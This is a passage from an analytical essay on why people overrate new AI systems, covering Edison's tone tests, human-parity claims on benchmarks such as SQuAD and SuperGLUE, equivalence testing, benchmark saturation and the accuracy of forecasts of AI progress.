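The psychologist Eleanor Gibson defined perceptual learning in 1963 as a "relatively permanent and consistent change" in how someone perceives something after practice or experience with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perceptual Learning* (2017) distinguishes this from brief effects, such as rocks seeming to move after someone stares at a waterfall, and from changes in taste or belief. By this definition, players who can now see that an old game's shadows fall the wrong way may have learned to perceive something new, but those who now find the game ugly because fashions have changed have not.

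If early observers overrated a system because they had untrained eyes or ears, experience should raise their sensitivity, and the gain should last. Merely asking them about a fault should not be enough. But learning is hard to separate from attention. Expert soccer defenders watch an opponent's hips for longer than novices do, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts this as perceptual learning because the experts' attention has changed permanently. It helps to check whether people improve as soon as someone points out a fault or only after practice.

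People with no training in computer graphics already have firm ideas about what looks real. Rademacher (2002), in *Measuring the Perceived Visual Realism of Images*, asked such people to judge whether images were "real" or "not real". In one set of experiments, which used only photographs, they called images with soft shadows real more often than those with hard shadows, and roughly painted cubes real much more often than smooth, spray-painted ones. The number of objects or lights made no clear difference.

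One possible reason is that people associated hard shadows and smooth surfaces with computer graphics, although such scenes are also unusual in daily life. Rademacher left open whether viewers look for realistic features or unrealistic ones. If they mostly look for faults they already know, a new system's output will seem real to them when it lacks those faults, whatever new ones it has.

### Tests designed for older systems

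Formal tests can become outdated in the same way. Researchers design a test to catch the errors that current systems make, so when a new system stops making those errors, the test can no longer show how far the system still is from human work. Microsoft's translation test, which used isolated sentences, is the clearest example.

A rating form might have a similar effect by directing attention to old faults. Schkade and Kahneman cite a study in which people estimating why a car might fail to start gave more weight to causes listed by name than to those lumped together as "other causes". A form that lists robotic sound and odd pauses could likewise lead listeners to give too little weight to a fault it leaves out.

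If an outdated test is to blame, a stricter one should lower the verdict immediately, even with the same kind of raters.

### Publicity and Edison's tone tests

Developers can win customers and funding with strong claims, which also make better headlines. If publicity is the main cause of overrating, claims should become stronger as they pass from the data to the public, while blind raters should be unaffected.

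An early example is the "tone tests" that Thomas Edison's company staged from 1915 to 1925 to sell phonographs. *Machines, Music, and the Quest for Fidelity* (Thompson, 1995) describes how a singer stood beside a phonograph and sang along with her own record. Sometimes she stopped while the record kept playing, and the audience tried to guess which it was hearing. In some shows the hall went dark, and when the lights came back on, the singer had gone and the phonograph was playing alone. The company sponsored more than 4,000 tests between 1915 and 1920.

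An Edison advertisement in Etude Magazine described a performance by the singer Mario Laurenti for 6,000 teachers and claimed that when he stopped, "the human ear could not tell that he had ceased to sing". In 2001, a digest of news about AT&T's synthetic voices made almost the same claim.

The singers made their live voices harder to tell apart from the recordings by imitating the machine. *Is It Live or Is It Edison?* (McKee, 2015) quotes a 1972 interview in which the soprano Anna Case recalled giving her voice "the same quality as the machine" at Carnegie Hall. It also cites the historian David Morton, who found that Edison chose singers for their ability to imitate their own records. Edison also used recordings made specially for the demonstrations and allowed only instruments that recorded well, such as strings and the flute.

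The company also influenced the press coverage. Thompson found nearly identical reports of a 1919 tone test in several Pittsburgh newspapers, and some of the same text in a small-town paper in Washington State in 1921. That paper's editor apparently forgot to adapt the company's wording and printed that the singer's voice came "from the rear of the auditorium (or behind the scenes)".

Reviewers who wrote their own reports disagreed. A Boston critic could tell voice from record only by watching the singer's lips, but noticed that she was adjusting her volume to match the machine. A New York critic thought Case's live tone slightly better than the record's, and another mocked the comparison. According to the website Recording History, some audiences could easily hear the difference and were impressed anyway.

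Thompson leaves open whether most listeners were fooled. She attributes the tests' success partly to the singers' imitation and partly to Edison's new discs, which sounded far better than any earlier recordings. At a recital in 1914, the audience burst out laughing when it heard one of the company's older cylinders, which must have made the new discs seem even better. McKee also cites the writer Greg Milner, who suggests that people today notice that music is recorded because they have grown up with recordings. The contrast with older recordings and listeners' inexperience with recorded music may therefore have contributed to the tone tests' success, along with publicity.

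Later listeners may have been no harder to impress. In *Edison as Record Producer*, Paolucci (1977) mentions similarly successful demonstrations in the 1970s and wonders what future generations will think of 1970s listeners' ears.

### Which explanation fits each case

No single explanation fits every case. The table lists the best-supported explanation for each case, along with others that the evidence doesn't rule out.

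| Case | Best-supported explanation | Also possible |
|---|---|---|
| Cornell box, 1986 | Easy viewing conditions | Too few viewers |
| Forecasts about *The Spirits Within*, 2001 | Judging from selected stills and clips | Novelty focus, publicity |
| "Photorealistic" in paper titles, 2016–2022 | Comparison with earlier systems | Publicity |
| Rendered portraits, 2015 | Leniency | Untrained eyes, in part |
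| Chinese-to-English translation, 2018 | Outdated test | Contrast; publicity for the wider claim |
| Tacotron 2, 2017 | Rating clips one at a time | Contrast, novelty focus |
| Old synthetic voices in later tests | Contrast | Stricter listeners |
| Unchanged chatbots, 2023–2024 | Rising expectations | Learning to notice faults |
| AI coding tools, 2025 | Nothing to compare with | Novelty focus, prior beliefs |

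Blind ratings count against the idea that a famous company or an exciting announcement swayed the raters. Microsoft's raters could still have noticed that some sentences were unusually smooth for machine output, so a blind test doesn't completely rule out novelty focus. But reading whole articles was enough to change the verdict of the professionals in Läubli and colleagues' study, as we would expect if the test was outdated.

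The Cornell box test was easy in a different way. Its viewers noticed the fuzzy shadows but may not have known whether they belonged to the real box or the rendering.

Rendered portraits need an explanation beyond the original five. Holmes and colleagues found that observers were lenient, which lets many fakes pass even if nobody is paying special attention to what is new.

Viewers in Gray and colleagues' study got better at judging AI faces after five minutes of training, and becoming less lenient accounts for only about half of their improvement. Five minutes is a short time to learn to see something new, so they could probably already see many of the faults but hadn't looked for them or hadn't known what they meant. This is evidence that attention matters, but it doesn't show that people had been attending to whatever had just improved.

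The best evidence for the contrast explanation comes from old synthetic voices. Their scores shifted in later tests but their ranking barely changed, as range-frequency theory predicts. However, listeners who had become stricter about every kind of fault could also have lowered all the scores without changing the order. The correlation between earlier and later scores can also be strong overall even if a few of the best voices changed places.

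Chatbot Arena voters also seem to have raised their standards without becoming better judges. If they had learned to notice important faults they used to miss, they should have become better at picking the stronger of two models. Rising expectations are a form of contrast, but one very strong model had no immediate effect on voters. A slowly rising average, as in Helson's theory, therefore fits better than a comparison with the last few answers.

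The evidence for perceptual learning is weaker overall, although nobody has tested it properly over several years. Experience is only correlated with skill at detecting AI images and voices. Viewers in Holmes and colleagues' study did not improve without feedback, and the best synthetic voice of 2010 still did well in 2021.

Publicity explains the headlines about Microsoft's system better than it explains the blind ratings. Self-interest doesn't fully explain even the developers' claims, because Microsoft and Google published much of the evidence against their own systems.

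The programmers in METR's experiment believed afterwards that AI had saved them time, which is harder to explain. Novelty focus could be the cause, but the belief may simply have followed from their earlier forecast that AI would save them time.

### How much evidence there is for novelty focus

There is almost no direct evidence for novelty focus in judgments of AI. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that tests whether people give too much weight to whatever has just improved. The available evidence consists of a few recollections and some suggestive individual cases. Perhaps the best of these is Lemley's willingness, in *Discover*, to discount the stiff faces in *The Spirits Within*, but the choice of preview material could also explain it.

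The most closely related experiments tested ordinary products. Across 11 studies, Garcia-Rada, John and Norton (2019), in *A Preference for Revision Absent Objective Improvement*, found that people prefer things described as revised, even when they are identical to the original. People were also less critical of flaws in a video game when they believed its makers had revised it, unless the researchers gave them a reason to distrust such revisions. Jie and Li (2015), in *Consumer Mere Newness Bias*, likewise found that people prefer newly released goods to older ones of identical quality.

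These studies show that believing something is new or revised can improve people's opinion of it. Novelty focus differs because it requires a real improvement that distracts people from the remaining flaws. A blind test would remove the effect of the label, but people could still notice the improvement.

New products can also gain an advantage without any error of attention. *The Evaluative Advantage of Novel Alternatives* points out that people avoid options that have disappointed them, so they seldom discover when a bad experience was just bad luck. Older options have had more time to get an unfairly poor reputation this way. Someone who gave up on an early chatbot after two bad answers might therefore exaggerate how much better the next one is. This would lead people to underrate the old chatbot, but it doesn't explain why they would think the new one equals a human.

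### An experiment that would isolate it

An experiment on novelty focus would need to give people different ideas of what had just improved, then have them judge the same output. Synthetic speech would suit this well because researchers can vary its clarity and the liveliness of its delivery separately.

The researchers would randomly divide listeners into two groups and play each group a set of practice clips before the main test. One group would hear very noisy voices with delivery as good as in the test clips. The other would hear voices as clear as in the test clips but with very flat delivery. A pilot study would confirm that people found the two sets of practice clips equally bad overall. In the main test, the first group would hear an improvement in sound, and the second would hear an improvement in delivery.

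Both groups would then rate identical clips without knowing where they came from. The clips would include human recordings and synthetic voices with every combination of two levels of clarity and two levels of liveliness. From the ratings, the researchers could estimate

overall rating = a + b × clarity + c × liveliness

separately for each group, where b and c are the weights that listeners give to the two qualities. Half of each group would first answer a specific question about the quality that had not improved for them. Everyone would finish by hearing pairs of clips and choosing the livelier one, to check whether they could hear the difference at all.

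| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Novelty focus | Listeners used to noise give clarity more weight than the other group does, and asking about delivery lowers their ratings of clear but flat voices |
| Contrast | Listeners used to noise give clarity less weight than the other group does |
| Untrained ears | Listeners do poorly at choosing the livelier clip, and asking about delivery changes little |

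Novelty focus and contrast predict opposite effects on the weights. Suppose the two levels of clarity in the test are 70 and 90 out of 100, and the noisy practice clips are at 20. The difference between 70 and 90 is 29% of the range heard by the first group, which practiced on the noisy clips, but the whole range heard by the second group. By Parducci's formula, the difference should therefore matter less to the first group. If novelty focus is strong enough to outweigh this effect, the difference should matter more to them.

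The human recordings would show whether novelty focus leads people to overrate the voices. If it does, listeners used to noise should rate the clear but flat voices closer to human speech than the other group does, and asking specifically about delivery should widen that gap. To measure the effect of publicity separately, the researchers could repeat the experiment and tell a random subset of listeners that the clips came from a newly released system.

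## How to read a benchmark result that claims human parity

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with an agreed scoring method. When a developer announces that a system has matched people on a benchmark, readers need to know who those people were and how precisely the test measured the difference between their scores and the system's.

### Why "no significant difference" doesn't mean "equal"

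The 1986 rendering test produced 11 right answers out of 20, which gives a 95% interval of about 32% to 77% for the long-run success rate. That range includes both pure guessing and the 76% expected of Ana, the invented viewer who was fairly good at telling photographs from fakes, so the test couldn't rule out either.

With only 20 viewers, at least 15 have to be right for the result to be significantly better than guessing. A group that would be right 65% of the time in the long run would reach 15 in only about one test in four. In the other three, a researcher could truthfully report no significant difference even though the viewers could see one, so a small test helps a developer who hopes to claim human parity this way.

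Equivalence testing removes that advantage. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains that researchers first choose the smallest difference that would matter, which sets a margin on either side of "no difference". They then run two one-sided tests to rule out a true difference below the lower limit or above the upper limit. In practice, they claim equivalence only if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies inside the margin. The standard version uses a 90% interval, so a 95% interval is slightly stricter. A blog post, *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, gives the example of medical researchers checking that a cheaper drug is neither worse nor better than an expensive one.

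Suppose researchers decide that viewers can't usefully tell a rendering from reality if they would be right between 45% and 55% of the time, a margin of 5 points. If the viewers really are guessing, the number of independent judgments that gives an 80% chance of demonstrating it is about

n = (1.96 + 1.28)² × 0.25 ÷ margin²

Here 1.96 comes from the 95% interval, 1.28 from the 80% chance of success, and 0.25 is the variance of a fifty-fifty guess.

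| Margin on either side of 50% | Judgments needed |
|---|---|
| 20 points | about 70 |
| 10 points | about 260 |
| 5 points | about 1,050 |
| 2 points | about 6,600 |

The 1986 result would have passed only with a margin of 27 points. Researchers can get more judgments by asking each viewer about many pictures, but one person's answers aren't fully independent, so they would need more judgments than the table shows.

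A large test can show both a statistically significant difference and equivalence within a set margin. Nightingale and Farid collected about 40,000 judgments of faces, and people were right 48.2% of the time. That is reliably below 50% but well within a margin of 5 points. The average hid a larger gap for White faces, where Miller and colleagues' figures work out to about 41%, outside the margin. Researchers should therefore decide beforehand which groups of items must pass separately.

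### Who the humans were

Even a precise comparison depends on the human baseline, the score that people got on the same test. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 101 papers that introduced benchmarks in which models answer questions about images. Fifty-two gave no human baseline, and another 28 gave a score but not the number of people tested. Only one mentioned a time limit, and only one mentioned the screen resolution.

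Kang and colleagues tested how much such details matter by having people answer 960 questions from ten of these benchmarks under different conditions. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%.

| Human accuracy | Question shown only after the image | Question also shown before the image |
|---|---|---|
| Image visible for 0.08 seconds | 66.9% | 68.7% |
| Image visible for as long as the person wanted | 75.8% | 81.0% |

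Of the 20 models tested, 13 beat people who had only glimpsed the image, but only 6 beat people who knew the question and could take their time. Few benchmark designers would give people just a glimpse, so the baselines in real disagreements usually differ less than these two.

Even the best of these conditions may have understated what people can do. On V\*, a benchmark about small details in large images, people scored at most 60.6%, while its designers had reported a human score of 98.95%. The two figures come from different sets of questions and different answer formats, but Kang and colleagues suspect that some details were too small to see on a fixed-size screen. If so, a model may have beaten people on those questions only because it had a clearer view of the images.

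Developers of the most advanced models also leave out such details. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of what AI models can do in chemistry and biology, developers should state how many people took the test, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they could use, and how their test differed from the model's. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three developers' reports from spring 2025 and found that they included many of the standard's recommended details inconsistently and that a few were missing from all three.

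A weak human baseline makes parity easier to claim. Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) examined SuperGLUE, a set of ten language-understanding tasks, in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* The best systems had beaten the human score on six of the tasks, but on most tasks people had answered far fewer questions than the machines. For BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, people had answered only 100, about 3% of the full test. They scored 89.0% and the best machine scored 92.4%. With 100 questions, the 95% confidence interval for the human score runs from about 81% to 94%, so the machine's lead could be due to chance.

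Declerck and colleagues also suspect that low pay lowered the human scores. Workers on one reading task earned about $3.60 an hour, and the best machine scored 4.7 points higher than they did. But machines also outscored humans on three tasks that paid $23.75 an hour, so low pay can't be the whole explanation.

Some of the official answers were wrong too. One passage describes shower gel as a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, yet the official answer to whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel is yes. A careful reader loses a point here, while a system trained on similar questions may have learned patterns that happen to predict the official answer. Declerck and colleagues concluded that nobody had shown these systems to be superhuman or people to be better.

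### The 2018 headlines about reading

In January 2018, Fortune's *Computer AI Can Now Read Better Than You Do* reported that a system built by the Chinese company Alibaba had scored 82.44 on a Stanford University reading test, against 82.304 for people. Luo Si, an Alibaba scientist, called this "the milestone where machines surpass humans in reading comprehension" in Alizila's *Alibaba AI Model Tops Humans in Reading Comprehension*.

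The test was the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD), for which Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) had paid crowd workers to write more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. Each answer is a string of words in the paragraph, so a system only has to find it and copy it out.

Alibaba's system scored 0.136 points above the human baseline, a lead of 13 questions out of 9,533. The margin of error on such a difference is about one point, so the result didn't show that the machine was better. Although that baseline was flawed, the result was good evidence that the system matched it, because with that many questions the system would probably have passed an equivalence test with a margin of 2 points.

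Rajpurkar and colleagues collected at least three answers to each test question and scored the second, as the "human" answer, against the others. They paid the workers who gave these extra answers $9 an hour and advised them to spend two minutes on every five questions, which works out to 24 seconds and 6 cents per question. The fact-checking organisation Full Fact, in *Are computers getting better than humans at reading?* (2018), quoted the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg as saying that the human score was meant to assess the quality of the dataset, not people's abilities.

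When workers disagreed, it was mostly over inessential words. The headline score, exact match, gave no credit to someone who answered "movement of the monsoon trough" if the others had put "monsoon trough". A second score, F1, gives partial credit for shared words:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the answer's words that are right, here 2 of 4 (ignoring "the"). Recall is the share of the right words that the answer includes, here 2 of 2. The answer therefore scores 0.67 instead of zero.

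People were still ahead on F1. The official SQuAD leaderboard lists a human F1 score of 91.2, which no system beat until September 26, 2018. In March of that year, a Google system led people by 1.6 points on exact match but trailed them by 1.5 on F1. One likely reason for this split is that systems had learned from tens of thousands of examples how workers usually choose the start and end of an answer, while the workers themselves got no feedback.

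The human F1 baseline was also uncertain. *NewsQA* (2016), a paper on a rival dataset, used a different method and put human F1 on SQuAD at 80.7, about ten points below the figure from SQuAD's creators.

### What later tests of reading showed

Six months before the headlines, *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) had shown that such systems could give wrong answers when one irrelevant sentence was added to each paragraph. In a passage about John Elway, who played in Super Bowl XXXIII at 38, the added sentence gave the jersey number of a quarterback named Jeff Dean in "Champ Bowl XXXIV". Asked which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, one system changed its answer from Elway to Dean.

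In June 2018, *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang) introduced SQuAD 2.0, which added more than 50,000 questions that the accompanying paragraph doesn't answer, so a system now had to recognise when to give no answer. The paper also acknowledged that the original human score was probably too low, because it came from one person's answers, and used a majority vote for the new score.

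Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, then retested more than 100 of the original systems. They could do this because SQuAD's organisers had required developers to upload their systems to a platform that kept them in working order. The researchers repeated the original procedure with other text and wrote no new kinds of question.

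| Change to the test | Change in people's F1 | Change in systems' F1 |
|---|---|---|
| One distracting sentence added | −3.4 | −28.8 |
| Unanswerable questions added | −1.7 | −19.5 |
| New York Times articles | −0.1 | −3.8 |
| Reddit posts | −2.9 | −14.0 |
| Amazon product reviews | −3.0 | −17.4 |

(The first row averages 16 systems and the second uses one design, retrained for the new questions. The change to a majority vote probably makes people's loss in the second row look smaller than it was.)

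Miller, Krauth and colleagues set a stronger baseline by answering about 1,000 questions from each test themselves, after practising on 500 with the official answers. On the original questions, they clearly beat the crowd workers and roughly tied with the best systems of 2020. On all three new kinds of text, they beat every system by a wide margin.

The headlines of 2018 overrated the system, which had matched hurried crowd workers at copying exact phrases out of Wikipedia. The scores exaggerated how close systems were to people, but the retest supports the benchmark as evidence of real progress. On new questions about other Wikipedia articles, the systems scored almost as well as on the original test, so developers had not simply learned to fit one set of questions over years of competition. Each point gained on the original test also went with a gain of at least a point on the news, Reddit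 and Amazon questions.

On March 20, 2019, a system passed the human scores for exact match and F1 on SQuAD 2.0, nine months after "Know What You Don't Know: Unanswerable Questions for SQuAD" presented the test as much harder than the original SQuAD.

### When a benchmark is saturated

Once the best models all score about the same on a benchmark, near the highest score anyone has reached, researchers call it saturated. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, judged 29 of 60 language benchmarks to be highly saturated. They measured saturation with an index:

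index = exp(−R²), where R = (best score − fifth-best score) ÷ standard error of the difference

An index near 1 means the gap between the top five models is small compared with the uncertainty in their scores. A low index means the benchmark still separates them.

Akhtar and colleagues' count of 29 depends heavily on how they estimated uncertainty. To stop a few huge benchmarks from dominating, they used the square root of the number of questions, so a test of 10,000 questions was treated as if it had 100. Suppose the best model scores 92% on such a test and the fifth-best 90%. Their method gives an index of 0.78, which they class as high saturation. With all 10,000 questions counted, the index is practically zero, because a two-point gap on that many questions is very unlikely to be chance. They found that changing this setting left the ranking of benchmarks much the same but moved most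 of them into a different category.

A saturated benchmark can no longer show which of the leading models is better. The models may have mastered the task, if the questions cover it well, but they may also share a weakness that the questions don't test, or all have similarly low scores. Saturation differs from human parity, because a benchmark may still distinguish between models long after they have all passed the human score.

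A plateau in benchmark scores can also lead people to underrate models. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that, in the coding benchmark SWE-benchVerified, many of the tasks models often failed had tests that rejected working solutions. Better coding ability would not raise a model's score on those tasks.

### Errors that nobody thought to test for

The original SQuAD could not show that systems answer unanswerable questions, because every question in it had an answer. Its designers fixed this after other researchers pointed out the weakness. In general, a benchmark counts only the kinds of error that its designers knew about and could score easily, so it can become outdated in the same way as Microsoft's translation test.

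This worry is much weaker when correctness is the only thing to judge. A proof checker such as Lean is a program that verifies every step of a mathematical proof written in a formal language. If it accepts a proof, the theorem follows from the stated assumptions, whatever readers think of it. The result doesn't depend on a human baseline, and later readers won't find a subtle flaw in the logic. People still need to check that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. They also can't infer from one proof how often the AI system would succeed on other problems, especially if its developers chose the problem.

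Some benchmark claims need little or no human judgment to check. Anyone can count a chess program's wins or time a piece of software. But a fast program may still be hard for people to maintain, so timing it settles only the claim about speed. For translations, voices and pictures, the claim is about what people perceive, so only people can settle it.

### Guarding against early overrating

Developers could make later checks much easier by saving a random sample of a system's output on the day of release, along with the human references, the instructions to raters and every rater's answers. Saving the system itself is even better because researchers can then give it new tasks, as they did with systems tested on SQuAD. If the owner of a commercial chatbot later changes or withdraws it, researchers may have only the saved output to study.

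A good retest would randomly assign half of a new group of raters to repeat the original test exactly. The other half would judge the same old output in a stricter test, with longer samples and newer systems for comparison. If the old output still matched the human reference in the repeat but was rated below it in the stricter test, the original test was too easy. If it was rated below the reference in both, either people had become more discerning or the first result had been luck.

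Each way of making a test stricter has a drawback. Adding newer systems can magnify small differences, so the retest needs a human reference too. Experts tend to catch faults that crowd workers miss, but they are expensive, and a test with two or three of them can easily be as inconclusive as the 1986 test with 20 viewers. Researchers can avoid an inconclusive result by setting the margin and then working out how many judgments they need before they hire anyone.

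Publishing the conditions of the human test takes the least effort. Kang and colleagues recommend reporting how long people saw each item, whether they knew the question beforehand, the size and resolution of the image, how many people judged each item and how much they agreed. They also recommend giving people and models the same questions, answer options and scoring. Declerck and colleagues want researchers to release each person's answers so others can recalculate the human score by a different method or compare the best participants with the worst.

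## Forecasting when a capability gap will close

A benchmark can show how far a system is from human performance today. To forecast when it will catch up, people also need to know how fast the gap is closing, and they can misjudge either one without misjudging the other.

### Level and pace

If a gap closes steadily,

time until it closes = gap today ÷ pace

Suppose a synthetic voice is really 10 points short of human speech on some scale and gains 2 points a year.

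| | Gap today | Pace per year | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 10 points | 2 points | 5 years |
| Today's voice overrated | 4 points | 2 points | 2 years |
| Voice overrated and pace underrated | 4 points | 0.5 points | 8 years |
| Only the pace underrated | 10 points | 0.5 points | 20 years |

Observers who overrate today's AI voice systems will expect human parity too soon, unless they also underestimate how fast the systems are improving, in which case they may expect it too late.

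The date alone doesn't reveal these errors. A forecaster who estimates a gap of 4 points and a pace of 0.8 points a year also gets the correct answer of 5 years, although both estimates are wrong. Asking forecasters for the gap and the pace separately is more informative, since a stricter test can check the gap estimate right away.

Overrating a system can make progress look slow. If the true gap was 12 points a year ago and is 10 now, the voice has improved by 2 points. An observer who judged it 4.5 points short last year and 4 points short this year will see only half a point of progress, because the first judgment was so generous that it left little room for improvement.

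### How long claims of parity took to hold up

The table below gives the time from the first prominent claim that a system had matched or nearly matched people to the first result, from any system, that held up under a stricter test.

| Task | First prominent claim | First result to survive a stricter test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portraits of strangers | Early 2022 | 2025, with trained viewers comparing pairs | About 3 years |
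| Short read speech | December 2017 | 2025, with listeners asked whether a voice was human | About 7 years |
| News translation | March 2018 | 2023–2024, with annotators marking errors | 5–6 years |
| Spoken conversation | No comparably specific claim | None in tests published by late 2026 | Still open |

These lags depend heavily on the choice of test. Untrained viewers could not pick out the fake faces even in the original experiment, so for them the lag is zero. Super-recognizers could still beat chance in 2025 after training, so by that standard the gap remains open. In Toral's retest, a 2019 translation system was about level with human translators from English to German, which would cut the lag to about a year. But newer systems did clearly worse than human translators in that direction when professionals marked the errors. For speech, counting from the 2001 digest about AT&T's voices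 would lengthen the lag to 24 years.

Three completed cases are also a very small sample, and probably a skewed one. Failed claims attract more attention than claims that were right from the start, and researchers have more reason to retest a claim that looks doubtful, so the typical lag may be shorter than the table suggests. Nobody ran the stricter tests every year, so some systems may also have been good enough before anyone checked. But averaging only the completed cases leaves out the gaps that are taking longest to close, which makes the average lag too short.

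The table is a reason to doubt a first announcement, but forecasters can't simply add five years to the next one.

### What AI researchers expected

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) surveyed 352 machine learning researchers in May and June 2016, before most of these claims, about when AI would reach various milestones. Each milestone went to a random subset of the researchers. One was translating most kinds of text between widely spoken languages about as well as a bilingual person who isn't a skilled translator. Another was reading a passage aloud so that an expert listener couldn't distinguish the recording from a voice actor's.

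The researchers estimated when each task would be feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year if it chose to. The table shows when they thought each task had a 50% chance of being feasible.

| Survey and method | Translation | Voice-actor speech |
|---|---|---|
| 2016, combining everyone's probabilities | 2024 | 2025 |
| 2016, median answer | 2023 | 2026 |
| 2022, median answer | 2027 | 2027 |

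The medians come from Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly*, which compared the 2016 survey with a repeat in 2022. Over those six years, the date for translation moved back by four years and the date for speech by one. Some of these medians can be uninformative. In a smaller 2019 survey, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), nine people estimated how long human-level translation would take, and their answers ranged from one year to 200, with a median of 10.

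By 2023 the forecasts were moving the other way. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers that autumn, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 had come out. Compared with 2022, the expected dates moved earlier for 21 of 32 tasks and later for 11, but the changes for translation and voice-actor speech were not statistically significant. The journal version, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), adds that 15 of the 18 tasks compared with the 2016 survey still had later expected dates than they did in 2016.

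The translation milestone has probably now been reached. By 2025 the best machine translation systems outranked commissioned human translations in most of the language pairs that WMT tested, and those translations should be a harder standard than the work of an untrained bilingual person. The evidence is weaker for law, science and literature. If the milestone has been reached, the 2016 forecast was close, and moving the date to 2027 made it less accurate.

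The speech milestone is harder to score because it requires an expert listener, and the 2025 test in which two commercial voices matched actors did not use one. AI Digest's *Timeline of AI forecasts*, updated in June 2026, still treated the milestone as open and gave it a 77% chance of being met by 2028.

### How good the surveys were

Levermore (2023) scored the 2016 forecasts using the Brier score:

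Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21. Their score would have been worse if all their predicted waiting times had been multiplied or divided by 1.5, so they had no strong bias toward dates that were too early or too late. When Levermore randomly shuffled their dates among the milestones, the score was 0.31, so the researchers evidently had some idea of which tasks AI would manage first.

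The 2022 survey's forecasts were much less accurate. By Alexander's count, nine milestones came earlier than respondents expected and none came later. AI had already reached some of them before the survey. In 2019 the program Pluribus had beaten professional poker players, including a World Series of Poker champion, but the median respondent in 2022 thought AI wouldn't be good enough to win that tournament until 2027.

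In this case, respondents underrated what existing systems could already do. They may have assumed that nobody would ask about something AI could already do, and so read the question as harder than it was. But that can't explain everything, because ChatGPT came out about three months after the survey closed and met five more milestones that respondents had expected to take between four and ten years.

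Alexander suggests that many respondents had no detailed model of progress and gave numbers that sounded reasonable. If "about six years" sounds right for a fairly hard problem, people will say it in 2016 and again in 2022, and the predicted date will move six years later. The median delay between the surveys was three years, halfway between six years and no delay.

The wording of the question also affects forecasts. Levermore notes that researchers asked in 2016 when AI would be able to write a top-40 song gave it an even chance within 10 years. Others in the survey were asked how likely this was within 10 years, and their median answer was 27.5%. A median date from such a survey can look much more precise than the opinions behind it.

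### Forecasts that were too slow

More recent forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts, including some of his own. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, by a small amount.

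| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of difficult math problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

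Todd was more bullish than most other forecasters on both tests, so their forecasts were further off than his. On FrontierMath, he expected AI to reach 97% in 2030.

He gives two main reasons for his errors. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast progress halfway between the old and new trends, but the new trend continued. He also failed to appreciate how scores rise when progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, where a rise from 2% to 4% is the same size as one from 10% to 20%.

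For example, suppose a model's score doubled last year from 5% to 10%. A forecaster who expects it to gain another 5 points each year will predict 25% in three years. If the score keeps doubling every year instead, it will reach 80%, and the forecaster will have greatly underrated the pace despite knowing both earlier scores.

Forecasters' knowledge of current capabilities was sometimes also out of date. METR's time horizon is the length of the longest software tasks an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take a human expert. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey that opened on April 20, 2026, when the published record at 80% success was 1.5 hours. Experts, superforecasters and the public all gave median forecasts of 3 to 3.5 hours for the end of the year. According to Todd, AI had already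 reached 3 hours that April. METR added the results of a newer model on May 8, while the survey was still open.

The largest errors were in mathematics. Todd cites a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a long-standing open problem, such as one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize Problems. The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. Todd put the chance of a solution by the end of 2027 at 7%. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that AI had solved one.

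This is strong evidence of a bias over those 18 months, but weaker evidence of a permanent one. The measures aren't independent, because the same unexpectedly good models raised most of them. Todd also found that most forecasters were right to expect little effect on economic growth and employment by now. He thinks his own revenue forecast of $225 billion by the end of 2026 may be too high.

### Overrating the system and underrating its progress

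These results are consistent with the cases in which people overrated a new system. Microsoft's translation claim was about what a system could do in 2018, while a FrontierMath forecast is about models that don't exist yet. A forecaster might accept that a chatbot already writes as well as a person and still think it unlikely to solve a famous problem next year.

Forecasters can also judge a capability's current level correctly but misjudge how fast it is improving. In 2025 the forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), de Neufville thought this had probably been true at the time, but that AI forecasters were now close. The mistake was suspecting that language models might be the wrong tool because they seemed poor at producing new insights.

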